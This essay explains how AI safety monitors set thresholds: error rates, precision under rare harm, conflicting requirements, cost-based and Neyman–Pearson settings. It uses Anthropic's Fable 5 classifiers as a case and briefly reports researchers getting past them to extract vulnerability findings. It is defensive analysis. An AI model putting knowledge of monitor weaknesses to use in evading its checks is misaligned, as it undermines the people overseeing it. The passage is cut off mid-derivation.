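# When no setting of an AI safety monitor meets every requirement

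## How a monitor's setting works, and when no setting is good enough

An AI safety monitor scores requests to an AI model, the model's outputs or other events for risk. When the score is high enough, the monitor triggers an action such as blocking, an alert or human review. How readily it acts usually depends on one adjustable number, its setting. People want the monitor to catch harm, leave legitimate use alone, treat groups of people alike and raise alarms that are worth reading, but sometimes no setting achieves all of this.

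Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on June 9, 2026, with classifiers around it. These smaller AI systems look for requests related to cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to a weaker model. Three days later, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the classifiers and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for all users. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new classifier, trained in response, that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Access returned on July 1. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the change that satisfied officials made things worse for programmers.

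### Scores, thresholds and errors

A monitor cannot directly observe whether a request is harmful, so it computes a score that tends to be higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and flags the request if the score exceeds a threshold. A flagged request is a true positive if it is harmful and a false positive if it is harmless. A request that passes is a false negative, or miss, if it is harmful and a true negative if it is harmless. Raising the threshold can only turn flags into passes, so it removes false positives and adds misses. Lowering the threshold does the reverse.

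The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The two have different denominators, and neither depends on how common harm is. Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and it does depend on how common harm is. Writing b for the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful:

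precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

When a company publishes a figure, readers can easily mistake one of these measures for another. The 99% above is a true positive rate for a single technique and can't be used to estimate the rate for harmful requests in general. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of all sessions, including harmful ones. If harmful sessions are rare, that figure will be close to the false positive rate per session, but the rate per request may be much lower because a session can contain many requests.

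Each threshold gives a monitor one TPR and one FPR. Plotting these pairs for every threshold, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A monitor that guesses at random produces a diagonal line. A perfect monitor's curve reaches the top left corner, where the monitor catches everything harmful and flags nothing harmless. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve, and changing the curve itself requires a different detector.

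Calibration is a separate property. A monitor is calibrated if about 20% of the cases it gives a 20% risk turn out to be harmful, and likewise for every other score. Its scores can then be read as probabilities, but they are not necessarily informative. If one case in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that gives every case a risk of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones.

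The threshold is the most familiar of four kinds of setting. Temperature is a number that divides a model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme. The abstention rate is the share of cases the system declines to decide, often passing them to a person instead. Filter strictness sets how wide a range of probably harmless requests a filter deliberately blocks to catch more harmful ones. Anthropic calls this range the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing the filter would block more harmless requests. A stricter filter is in effect one with a lower threshold, so the arithmetic below covers both.

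### An example monitor

Suppose a monitor scores 1,000,000 exchanges a day between users and a chatbot, and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. The scores of harmless exchanges follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred at 0, and those of harmful exchanges follow one centred at 3. Both have a standard deviation of 1. This is a good detector by ordinary standards, because a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 98% of the time.

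If the operator wants to catch at least 95% of harmful exchanges, the threshold can be at most 3 − 1.645, or about 1.36, because 95% of a bell curve lies above the point 1.645 spreads below its centre. At that threshold the monitor also flags 8.8% of harmless traffic, which is nearly 88,000 exchanges a day. If the operator also wants to flag at most 0.1% of harmless traffic, the threshold must be at least 3.09, because only 0.1% of a bell curve lies more than 3.09 spreads above its centre. No threshold meets both requirements, and at 3.09 the monitor catches just 46% of harmful exchanges.

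| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100 | Harmless exchanges flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 95 | about 88,000 | 0.1% |
| 2.33 | 75 | about 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 3.09 | 46 | about 1,000 | 4% |
| 4.25 | 11 | about 11 | 50% |

To meet both requirements, the operator needs a detector that separates the two kinds of exchange more widely, with their centres 1.645 + 3.09, or about 4.74, standard deviations apart. Even then, most flags would be wrong. The detector would flag 95 harmful exchanges a day and roughly 1,000 harmless ones, a precision of just under 9%.

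The low precision comes mainly from the rarity of harm. If one exchange in 100 were harmful instead of one in 10,000, the original monitor with its threshold at 3.09 would have a precision of about 82%, with the same TPR and FPR. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds of harm before anyone looks at the score, multiplied by TPR divided by FPR. Here the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the TPR has to be about 10,000 times the FPR for half of the flags to be right. The example monitor reaches that ratio at a threshold of 4.25, where it misses 89 of the 100 harmful exchanges. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the monitor classifies about 99.9% of exchanges correctly at a threshold of 3.09, and a monitor that never flagged anything would classify about 99.99% correctly.

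Raw scores such as 1.36 or 3.09 are not probabilities, but the operator can convert them using the two bell curves and the base rate. A score of exactly 3.09 corresponds to a 1.2% chance of harm, and a score has to reach about 4.57 before harm is as likely as not. At 1.36 the chance is about 0.0065%, which is below the base rate, so an operator who insists on catching 95% of harm must act on some exchanges that are slightly less likely to be harmful than the average exchange. The conversion calibrates the monitor but doesn't change the order of the exchanges, so the ROC curve and the conflict between the requirements stay the same.

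### When several requirements leave no setting

The same reasoning works without bell curves. Each requirement defines a set of allowed settings, and a setting is feasible if it belongs to all of these sets. In the example, catching 95% requires a threshold of at most 1.36, while the limit on false positives requires a threshold of at least 3.09, so no threshold meets both requirements.

Real lists of requirements are longer. For instance, the operator's reviewers may be able to read at most 20,000 flags a day, which in the example requires a threshold of about 2.06 or more. When there is only one setting to choose and each requirement allows an unbroken range of values for it, a list of requirements is impossible to meet only if at least two of them conflict with each other. This follows from the one-dimensional case of a theorem by the mathematician Eduard Helly, which states that if every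 two of a finite number of ranges overlap, then all of them share at least one point.

To prove this, let L be the highest lower end of any range and U the lowest upper end. If every two ranges overlap, the range that starts at L overlaps the range that ends at U, so L cannot be greater than U. Any setting from L to U is then at or above every lower end and at or below every upper end, so it belongs to every range. Therefore, if no setting is feasible, L is greater than U, and the two requirements that supply L and U already exclude each other.

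In practice, an operator with a dozen demands on one threshold can check whether they conflict by comparing only two, the one that sets the highest minimum and the one that sets the lowest maximum. In the example, these are the 0.1% limit and the 95% catch rate. Relaxing one of them may not be enough, though, because other pairs may also conflict. If the operator drops the 0.1% limit, the reviewers' capacity still requires a threshold of at least 2.06, while the catch rate requires one of at most 1.36.

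The condition about unbroken ranges excludes some requirements. Requirements such as "catch at least this much" or "flag at most that much" satisfy it, because TPR and FPR can only fall as the threshold rises. A requirement that two groups of people have equal error rates may not. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (Chen and Wu, 2020) showed that a classifier trained to treat two groups equally at one threshold can stop doing so when the threshold changes, because two groups can have equal shares of scores above one threshold and still have different score distributions. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper also derived an upper bound on the gap between the groups. The bound shrinks to zero at both ends of the scale, where the monitor flags everybody or nobody and so treats the groups alike. It does not show that the gap in between is large, but it is easy to construct a case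 where it is.

Suppose that the example monitor serves two groups of users, and that harmless exchanges from the second group score a little higher, with their centre at 0.5 instead of 0. (Perhaps its members write in a dialect that was scarce in the training data.) Harmful exchanges score the same in both groups. The operator now has three requirements:

- Catching at least 80% of harmful exchanges allows thresholds up to 2.16.
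- Flagging at most 10% of harmless exchanges in either group allows thresholds from 1.78 upwards.
- Keeping the two groups' false positive rates within one percentage point of each other allows thresholds below about −2.22 and above about 2.72, and nothing in between.

Any two of these requirements can be met together, but no threshold meets all three. Thresholds from 1.78 to 2.16 satisfy the catch rate and the 10% limit. Thresholds below −2.22 satisfy the catch rate and the equality requirement, by flagging nearly everyone. Thresholds above 2.72 satisfy the 10% limit and the equality requirement. An operator who checked the requirements only in pairs would miss the conflict.

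The allowed set can have more than two pieces. *Local Law 144* (2023), a study of ways to measure bias in hiring tools, includes an example in which candidates from one group score either very low or very high, while the other group's scores cluster in the middle. A low cut-off rejects only members of the first group and a high cut-off selects only members of it, so raising the cut-off shifts the disadvantage from the first group to the second. The groups' selection rates must cross somewhere in between. This adds a narrow band of cut-offs with equal rates to the two useless bands at the extremes, where everyone or no one is selected.

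"Equal rates" is also ambiguous until someone specifies which rate. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) found in an experiment that as the threshold rose, the gap between groups in false positive rates approached zero while the gap in false negative rates approached one, the maximum. The same high threshold would pass an audit of false positive rates and fail an audit of false negative rates about as badly as possible.

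Helly's result also changes when a monitor has more than one adjustable number. With two, each requirement allows a region of the plane, and even if these regions have no dents or holes, one has to check the requirements three at a time.

### Three kinds of conflict

Once we know which requirements conflict, asking how a better detector would affect the conflict helps us decide what to do.

Some conflicts would disappear with a better monitor, even an imperfect one. In the example, the two original requirements become compatible once the centres are 4.74 apart. Anthropic's biology filter looks like a partial case. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, describes how the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, taking care to exempt harmless uses, and then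 retrained it. In the company's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the next version of the model, in September, also brought roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users.

Interventions fall when a detector improves, but they also fall when the operator raises the threshold on an unchanged detector and accepts more misses, so the miss rate is needed to distinguish the two. Anthropic states that its retrained biology classifier is better at separating harmless requests from risky ones and "would still generally trigger" on harmful content, but it gives no rate for this. A real improvement seems likely, though its size is hard to judge. The June cybersecurity classifier's extra protection, by contrast, came at least partly from accepting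 more false positives. Earlier that month, a spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that users might see more of them as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

Other conflicts persist for every detector that makes any errors. The simplest is between catching all harm and flagging nothing harmless. No threshold does both, because two bell curves overlap however far apart their centres are. A less obvious conflict arises when groups have different base rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a calibrated score for two groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which the underlying signal separates positive from negative cases equally well in both. At any shared threshold, the score wrongly flags a larger share of the negative cases in the 50% group than in the 30% group, and it misses a smaller share of the positive ones. A better detector narrows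 the gap between the groups because it makes fewer errors, but the gap closes fully only when there are no errors. Fairness research has proved general results of this form.

Even a perfect detector would not resolve every conflict, because people disagree about what it should detect or which errors matter most. After the August update, Fable 5 still passed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. These requests are dual-use, meaning that a drug developer and a person building a weapon could ask the same question. The drug developer regards the block as a false positive, but Anthropic regards it as correct, and a detector that matched Anthropic's definition perfectly would block the developer every time. The false positive rate therefore depends on who decides which requests are harmless. Anthropic addresses this conflict largely through who gets access, not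 through the monitor's setting. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is for everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine.

People can disagree about errors even when they accept the same definition of harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives three examples. For a screening test that leads only to a second look, equal false negative rates across groups may matter most. For a decision about whether to detain someone, equal false positive rates matter more, because each false positive locks up a person who would have committed no offence. A physician who applies one clinical score threshold to every patient needs calibration above all. People with these different priorities could agree on every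 figure in the same ROC curves and still ask for different thresholds.

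## The view that the best setting follows from the cost of each error

In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, people who read the same ROC curve and want different thresholds disagree mainly about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. "Catch at least 95% of harmful exchanges" and "flag at most 0.1% of harmless ones" are rough ways of saying that misses and false alarms are both serious. Neither requirement specifies how many false alarms the speaker would accept to avoid one miss. Once somebody states that number, each setting has an expected loss, and the best setting is the one with the lowest expected loss, even if it breaks both of the original requirements.

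The strongest version of this view adds that anyone who runs a monitor has to weigh misses against false alarms. Every threshold trades one for the other at some rate, so an operator who never considers how bad each error is still ends up with a rate they haven't examined.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a calibrated monitor gives an exchange a probability p of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the exchange has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since the flag is a mistake only if the exchange is harmless. Letting it pass has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

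p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag anything with more than a 1 in 101 chance of harm.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the standard reference for this rule in machine learning. The costs can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness, as long as one scale covers both errors. Correct decisions can also have costs, because a reviewer spends time on true positives. C_FP is then the extra cost of flagging a harmless exchange instead of passing it, and C_FN is the extra cost of passing a harmful one instead of flagging it. Elkan points out that the costs of the four outcomes affect the decision only through a single number, which determines the threshold.

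For the example monitor, the rule gives these settings:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag above this chance of harm | Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100 | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.57 | 6 | 0.0002% |
| 100 | 1% | 3.04 | 49 | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.27 | 77 | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 0 | 99.9 | 51% |

The setting in the first row maximises accuracy, because accuracy counts every error equally. It misses 94 of every 100 harmful exchanges. Few people would choose it on purpose, but accuracy is still a very common measure. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them.

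Each tenfold rise in the cost of a miss lowers the threshold by 0.77. A tenfold rise in the base rate lowers it by almost exactly the same amount, though for a different reason. The cut-off in the second column stays the same, but every exchange becomes more likely to be harmful, so lower scores now reach the cut-off.

The same rule picks out a point on the ROC curve. With base rate b, the expected cost per exchange is b × (1 − TPR) × C_FN + (1 − b) × FPR × C_FP. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use this formula to draw lines of equal cost across the ROC graph. Their slope is:

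slope = ((1 − b) / b) × (C_FP / C_FN)

Lines nearer the top left corner represent less harm from errors, so the best setting is the point where the curve touches the lowest-harm line it can reach. In the example, where a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the lines have a slope of about 100. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only while it raises the true positive rate by at least one percentage point for every 0.01 percentage points it adds to the false positive rate.

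This method needs a cost for each kind of error, and researchers usually have to assume both. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) openly assumes them for a monitor that reads a language model's internal features to catch errors before a customer sees them. It puts a miss at $50, a false alarm at $0.42 and the error rate at 2%. The cheapest threshold catches 99% of errors with almost no false alarms, and reduces the expected cost of 1,000 queries from $1,000 to $8.96. The exact costs probably matter little here because the monitor separates errors from correct outputs so cleanly. They matter much more for a detector like the example monitor, whose two kinds of score overlap. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), on monitors for AI agents, sets out the cost-based objective but uses a cap on false alarms instead, and does not measure what a false alarm costs in any application.

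### Reading the costs back from a threshold

The rule also works in reverse. If p is the chance of harm for an exchange exactly at the threshold, whoever chose that threshold is acting as though one miss is as bad as (1 − p) / p false alarms. In the example monitor, the 0.1% limit on false positives requires a threshold of at least 3.09, where the chance of harm is about 1 in 86. That implies a miss is at most as bad as 85 false alarms. The 95% catch rate requires a threshold of 1.36 or lower, which implies a miss is at least as bad as 15,000 false alarms. These bounds differ by a factor of about 180, so no single weighting of the two errors fits both requirements.

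The ratio depends on the chance of harm at the threshold, not on the precision. At a threshold of 3.09, the precision is 4%, which is higher than the chance of harm there because the flagged exchanges include some with much higher scores. Calculating the ratio from the precision would give 24 instead of 85.

Some popular methods for choosing a threshold imply an unstated cost ratio. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one of its guardrail thresholds by the Youden index, which picks the point where TPR minus FPR is largest. The ROC curve has a slope of 1 there, so the implied cost of a miss is (1 − b) / b false alarms, the number of harmless cases for each harmful one. This ratio is 9,999 for the example monitor, and the resulting threshold of 1.5 flags 6.7% of harmless traffic. If harm became ten times rarer, the implied cost of a miss would rise about tenfold without anyone choosing that change.

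*MAS-Guard* (2026) tunes its guardrail prompts for balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, which is largest at the same point. It also limits the false positive rate to 1%. Applied to the example monitor, that limit would move the threshold to 2.33 and reduce the implied ratio from 9,999 to about 840, so the limit would determine the threshold more than balanced accuracy would.

Such a recipe can badly suit the people it is for, as a medical example shows. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, predicted death from coronary heart disease within 30 years for 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of it. The Youden index put the cut-off at a risk of 30.6%. For anyone whose own weighting of the two errors called for a much higher or lower threshold, using that cut-off was worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

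### Decision curve analysis

Medicine has a method built on this link between thresholds and costs. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start from the risk at which a patient would just accept treatment. A man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below, regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For a threshold probability p_t and n patients, the net benefit of a model is:

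net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

The last factor converts false positives into the number of true positives that would cancel them out. The analyst calculates the net benefit at every plausible threshold and compares it with the policies of intervening for everyone and intervening for no one. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) did this in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* for 740 men whose blood tests had led doctors to recommend a biopsy. They judged that most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%, and the model had a higher net benefit than either policy across that range.

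Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, say it is a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding" to think that a decision curve can be used to choose the threshold. People first have to work out from the harms which thresholds are reasonable, and only then can they use the curve to judge whether a model is worth using.

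The method gives a rough idea of how much the example monitor is worth. At a ratio of 100, its 49 daily catches and roughly 1,200 false alarms are worth the same as 37 catches with no false alarms. At a ratio of 1,000,000, the figure is 99.4, but flagging every exchange, which needs no monitor, would score 99.0.

A monitor that scores well on detection may still do no better on cost than never intervening. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that watch a simulated robot arm, stop it when it seems to be failing and restart the task. It assigned a cost of 1 to a restart and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt. For one monitor on one of the two main test sets, stopping was worthwhile only if false alarms interrupted fewer than 1.01% of successful attempts, and the actual rate was 7.25%. Conventional measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors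 in 61 of 75 comparisons, but no monitor beat never intervening in any of the 15 comparisons based on cost. When thresholds were set to minimise cost directly, five of eight configurations raised no alarms.

The costs there were also assumptions, and some monitors were better than having no monitor when the robot was weakened and failed more often. But the result supports the cost view on an important point, which is that a monitor can detect failures well and still be worse than having none.

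### Very large and uncertain losses

The rule sets no lower limit on the threshold. At a ratio of a million, the example monitor flags half of harmless traffic, and at a billion it flags 99%. *Removable Defects* (2026) describes a detector sliding "toward paranoia" as the stakes rise and treats this as what a well-built system should do. That is reasonable when the stakes are known but harder to accept when they are a guess.

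Suppose the operator is 99% sure that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 100 million times as bad. In expectation, a miss is then about a million times as bad, and the threshold drops from 2.27 to about 0. If the chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, the monitor would flag 23% of harmless exchanges rather than 51%. Hardly anyone could justify choosing one of these probabilities over the other, yet the choice affects more than a quarter of all traffic.

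Defenders of the rule reply that C_FN is the extra loss to expect from letting one exchange through, which may be far smaller than the worst outcome, because most attempts fail, other safeguards exist and some of the information is available elsewhere. They add that each false alarm may do more harm as false alarms become more common. A chatbot that refuses half of all legitimate requests will lose its users, so the simple rule is wrong to assume that every refusal causes the same loss.

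Ordinary uncertainty about the harm from each error also does less damage than it appears to. If a miss is really as bad as 1,000 false alarms and the operator believes it is as bad as 2,000, the example monitor loses only about 4% of its net benefit. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for systems that decide when to call a language model about an event in a data stream. Random variation of about 30% in the price of a call raised total costs by less than 5%, though much larger variation raised them by 15–20%.

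Flores and colleagues offer a way to work with a range of costs. Guidelines for giving tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer differ on the risk that justifies it, from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers averaged each prediction model's losses over only that range. A model they had tuned for a 2% threshold was the best of four by this measure, though it was the worst when they averaged over all possible costs.

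These replies work well when costs are uncertain by a factor of two or three. They help much less when a loss might be as bad as a thousand false alarms or a hundred million, because somebody still has to choose the upper end of the plausible range, and that choice largely determines the answer.

### Harms without a common scale

Some people deny that the two kinds of error can be weighed against each other. On their view, a death and a programmer's lost ten minutes are different kinds of thing, and no number of lost minutes adds up to a death. The usual reply is that people who hold this view still make such trade-offs in practice. *SafeHarbor* (2026), which presents a guardrail for AI agents, states a "zero-tolerance principle" for safety risks. Its chosen setting nevertheless lets through just under 0.5% of harmful requests and allows about a quarter of harmless ones to take a faster route.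 A stricter setting let through almost no harmful requests, but left only about 10% of harmless ones on the fast route. The designers therefore weighed safety against speed, and accepted some harmful requests to keep the guardrail faster.

That reply shows less than it seems to. Suppose an operator promises never to flag more than 0.1% of harmless exchanges. At the original base rate, the threshold of 3.09 implies that a miss is as bad as 85 false alarms. If harm becomes ten times as common, the same threshold implies that a miss is only as bad as about 8.5, although nobody has changed their mind about how bad a miss is. A defender of the cost view would call this inconsistent and say the operator should lower the threshold. A critic can answer that the operator chose the threshold to keep a promise to harmless users, not to weigh one error against the other, and that the ratio is a by-product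 of the arithmetic.

An implied cost ratio therefore accurately describes what a setting does, but it is a poor guide to what the person who chose the setting believes. It is still worth calculating, because people who learn that their setting implies a ratio of 8.5 may want to change it, even if they would never have agreed to name a ratio in advance.

### People with different costs

A doctor can use a different threshold for each patient. Vickers and colleagues describe a patient with school-age children who would accept a biopsy at a lower risk than an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures. In their example, people worried enough to act on a risk below 2 or 3% do better to have the biopsy without consulting the model. A chatbot's monitor usually has one threshold for everybody. A single probability cut-off would be best for all groups if everyone weighed the two kinds of error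 the same way, but not everyone does.

*HRGuard* (2026), a guardrail against manipulation in long conversations, doesn't claim that any setting is universally best and leaves providers to adjust the setting to their own tolerance for risk. This leaves open whether a provider should count its own costs, those of the user who loses a legitimate answer, or those of a third person whom a harmful answer might hurt.

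There is more than one way to average people's views of how bad each error is, and the results can differ. Suppose one person would act at a 10% risk and another at 40%. The first thinks a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms, the second as bad as 1.5. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm for both, a miss averages 5.25 units and the shared threshold is 16%. If a miss counts as one unit for both instead, a false alarm averages 0.39 units and the threshold is 28%. The two people have the same preferences in both calculations, but the choice of unit determines which of them has more influence on the threshold.

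Flores and colleagues face the same question in prostate cancer screening. They argue that the harm of a miss should be the fixed unit, because patients tend to agree about the value of survival and disagree about the side effects of treatment. That may be right for prostate cancer, but it is a claim about what people have in common, and the harm of each error isn't enough to establish it.

### Tuning a guardrail for several aims at once

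Engineers who don't want to fix the costs in advance often measure many configurations and then compare the trade-offs. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, did this on a small scale with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model. He combined four optional safety instructions, two against malware and two against jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its rules), with three modes of a content filter, giving 48 configurations. The filter replaces a response with a refusal if a classifier puts the chance of harm at 0.5 or more in "mild" mode, or 0.8 or more in "strict" mode. Despite its name, strict mode should therefore block less than mild mode.

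He tested each configuration on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. With no safeguards, the classifier judged the response harmful for 48% of the malware requests, 98% of the jailbreaks and 42% of the harmless prompts. Four configurations in his results are undominated on these three rates, which means that no other configuration is at least as good on all three and better on one. All four use the mild filter:

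| Safety instructions | Malware | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both jailbreak instructions | 38% | 90% | 30% |
| Second jailbreak, second malware | 40% | 90% | 20% |
| Both jailbreak, second malware | 42% | 90% | 16% |
| Both jailbreak, first malware | 44% | 88% | 22% |

A Pareto front is the set of options for which no alternative is better on one aim without being worse on another. It excludes configurations that nobody should want, but it doesn't choose among the rest. For an automated search, Abdulkadir combined the aims into one score, with weights of 0.4 for malware, 0.4 for jailbreaks, 0.1 for harmless prompts and 0.1 for delay. The search found settings about as good as the best of the 48 in roughly an eighth of the time. He acknowledges that he picked the weights by hand, and they affect which settings score best.

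If we apply these weights to the raw rates in the table and leave out delay, the second configuration has the best (lowest) score, 0.540, but the other three score between 0.542 and 0.550. Raising the weight on harmless prompts above 0.2 makes the third configuration the best, and lowering it below 0.08 makes the first the best. The fourth can be the best only if jailbreaks have more than twice the weight of malware.

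The measurements can't support such fine distinctions. Each set has 50 prompts, so a difference of two percentage points is a single prompt. The same classifier both filters the responses and grades them, so it can't detect its own mistakes. The last column doesn't really measure over-blocking, because a refusal to a harmless prompt would normally count as a harmless response, and a filter that refused everything would therefore score very well.

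Larger projects involve the same choice of weights. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) used an AI agent to write and improve the code around a language model, and scored each version on accuracy, safety and the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processed. It gave equal weight to one point of safety, one point of accuracy and a saving of 1,000 tokens. The resulting code scored 0.781 on safety, against 0.569 for a search that optimized accuracy alone. The weights are at least explicit, so a hospital that finds them unreasonable can change them and run the search again.

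A system can present the whole front and let somebody else choose. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) objects that such a system "defers that choice instead of supporting it", and asks the decision-maker for an operational target. Setting that target still requires judging how much of one aim to give up for another.

*CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring and regulating AI risk, notes that minimising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives an undominated option, but that some undominated options may not be best under any weights. Suppose three filters miss 10%, 20% and 30% of attacks and block 30%, 26% and 10% of harmless requests. The middle filter is undominated, but it is not best under any pair of weights. Sending each request to one of the other two filters at random would miss 20% of attacks on average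 and block only 20% of harmless requests. Someone who still prefers the middle filter must care about something the two averages leave out, such as applying the same rule to every user.

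## The view that some error rates must never exceed a limit

An operator who promises never to flag more than 0.1% of harmless exchanges has set a limit without estimating how bad a false alarm or a missed harmful exchange would be. Some people think the most serious errors should always be handled this way. The operator sets a limit on the error rate that matters most, reduces the other as far as that limit allows, and does not deploy the monitor if the result is inadequate.

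A limit on false positives protects harmless users from other people's behaviour. Under the cost rule, a rise in attacks lowers the threshold, so harmless users get more wrongful flags. Under a 0.1% limit, the monitor still flags at most one harmless exchange in 1,000. The operator also doesn't need a base rate or a cost for each error. Anthropic tuned its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against jailbreaks, to a fixed refusal rate.

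The limit can apply to either type of error. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* describes both versions for medicine. A doctor choosing high-risk patients for a treatment can cap the false positive rate and find as many high-risk patients as possible within that cap. A doctor looking for low-risk patients who could skip a procedure can set a minimum true positive rate and reduce false positives as far as that allows. Swapping the labels of the two groups turns one problem into the other, so the same mathematics covers both.

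### The best rule under a limit

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out which rule catches the most under a limit on false positives. Let f₁(x) be how likely some evidence x is in a harmful case, and f₀(x) how likely it is in a harmless one. The aim is to make the TPR as large as possible while keeping the FPR at or below a limit c. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that the best rule compares the likelihood ratio with a cut-off η:

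flag if f₁(x) / f₀(x) > η, pass if f₁(x) / f₀(x) < η

The operator may need to decide at random whether to flag a case exactly at the cut-off. In *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems*, the operator picks η and the probability of flagging such a case so that the FPR equals c.

Flagging every case with evidence x adds f₀(x) to the FPR and f₁(x) to the TPR. The operator should therefore flag the evidence with the highest ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) first and stop when the FPR reaches the limit. To prove this, compare this likelihood-ratio rule with any other rule that respects the limit. f₁ is at least η × f₀ wherever only the likelihood-ratio rule flags, and at most η × f₀ wherever only the other rule flags. Adding up these differences shows that the likelihood-ratio rule's TPR minus the other rule's is at least η times its FPR minus the other rule's.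 The likelihood-ratio rule's FPR equals the limit, so the difference in FPR can't be negative, and the other rule can't have a higher TPR.

In the example monitor, the likelihood ratio at a score s is e^(3s − 4.5). The ratio rises with the score, so no other use of the same scores catches more harmful exchanges within a given limit than a threshold does. A 0.1% limit puts the threshold at 3.09, where the ratio is about 118 and the monitor catches 46 of the 100 harmful exchanges.

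This calculation doesn't use the base rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with two bell curves whose centres are 2 standard deviations apart. A 5% limit gives a threshold of 1.65 whatever the base rate. The threshold that minimises total errors does depend on the base rate. It is 1, with an FPR of 16%, when positive and negative cases are equally common, and falls to 0.65, with an FPR of 25.7%, when positive cases are twice as common as negative ones.

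The two views can still lead to the same setting at a given time. For example, a threshold of 3.09 is also the best choice for somebody who thinks a miss is as bad as 85 false alarms. The views lead to different choices when circumstances change, and when even the best available setting is poor.

If the operator also insists on catching 95% of harmful exchanges, no threshold can do so within the 0.1% limit, so on this view the operator should not deploy. That advice makes sense only if the operator withholds the chatbot, or the capability that makes it dangerous, as Anthropic partly did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Switching off the monitor but leaving the chatbot running would let through all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 54. Legitimate users, however, lose access to whatever is withheld, which a defender of the cost view will call one more unstated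 trade-off. A defender of limits can answer that withholding the product gives the operator a strong reason to build a better detector, whereas an operator who weighs costs will usually find some setting at which to launch.

The exact value of a limit is also arbitrary. Nothing special happens at 0.1%, and raising this limit to 0.11% would add 100 false alarms a day and catch about one more harmful exchange. This is a fair objection to any particular limit but a weaker objection to having one, because an operator who accepts the argument once can accept it ten times and end up at 0.2%.

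### A limit on the share of wrong flags

An operator may instead want to limit the share of flags that are wrong, since reviewers tend to stop reading alarms that are nearly always false. Let α be the largest share of wrong flags the operator will accept, so that precision must be at least 1 − α. With base rate b, the formula for precision gives:

(TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)) ≥ 1 − α

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the TPR terms gives TPR × b × α ≥ FPR × (1 − b) × (1 − α), and therefore:

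TPR / FPR ≥ (1 − b)(1 − α) / (b × α)

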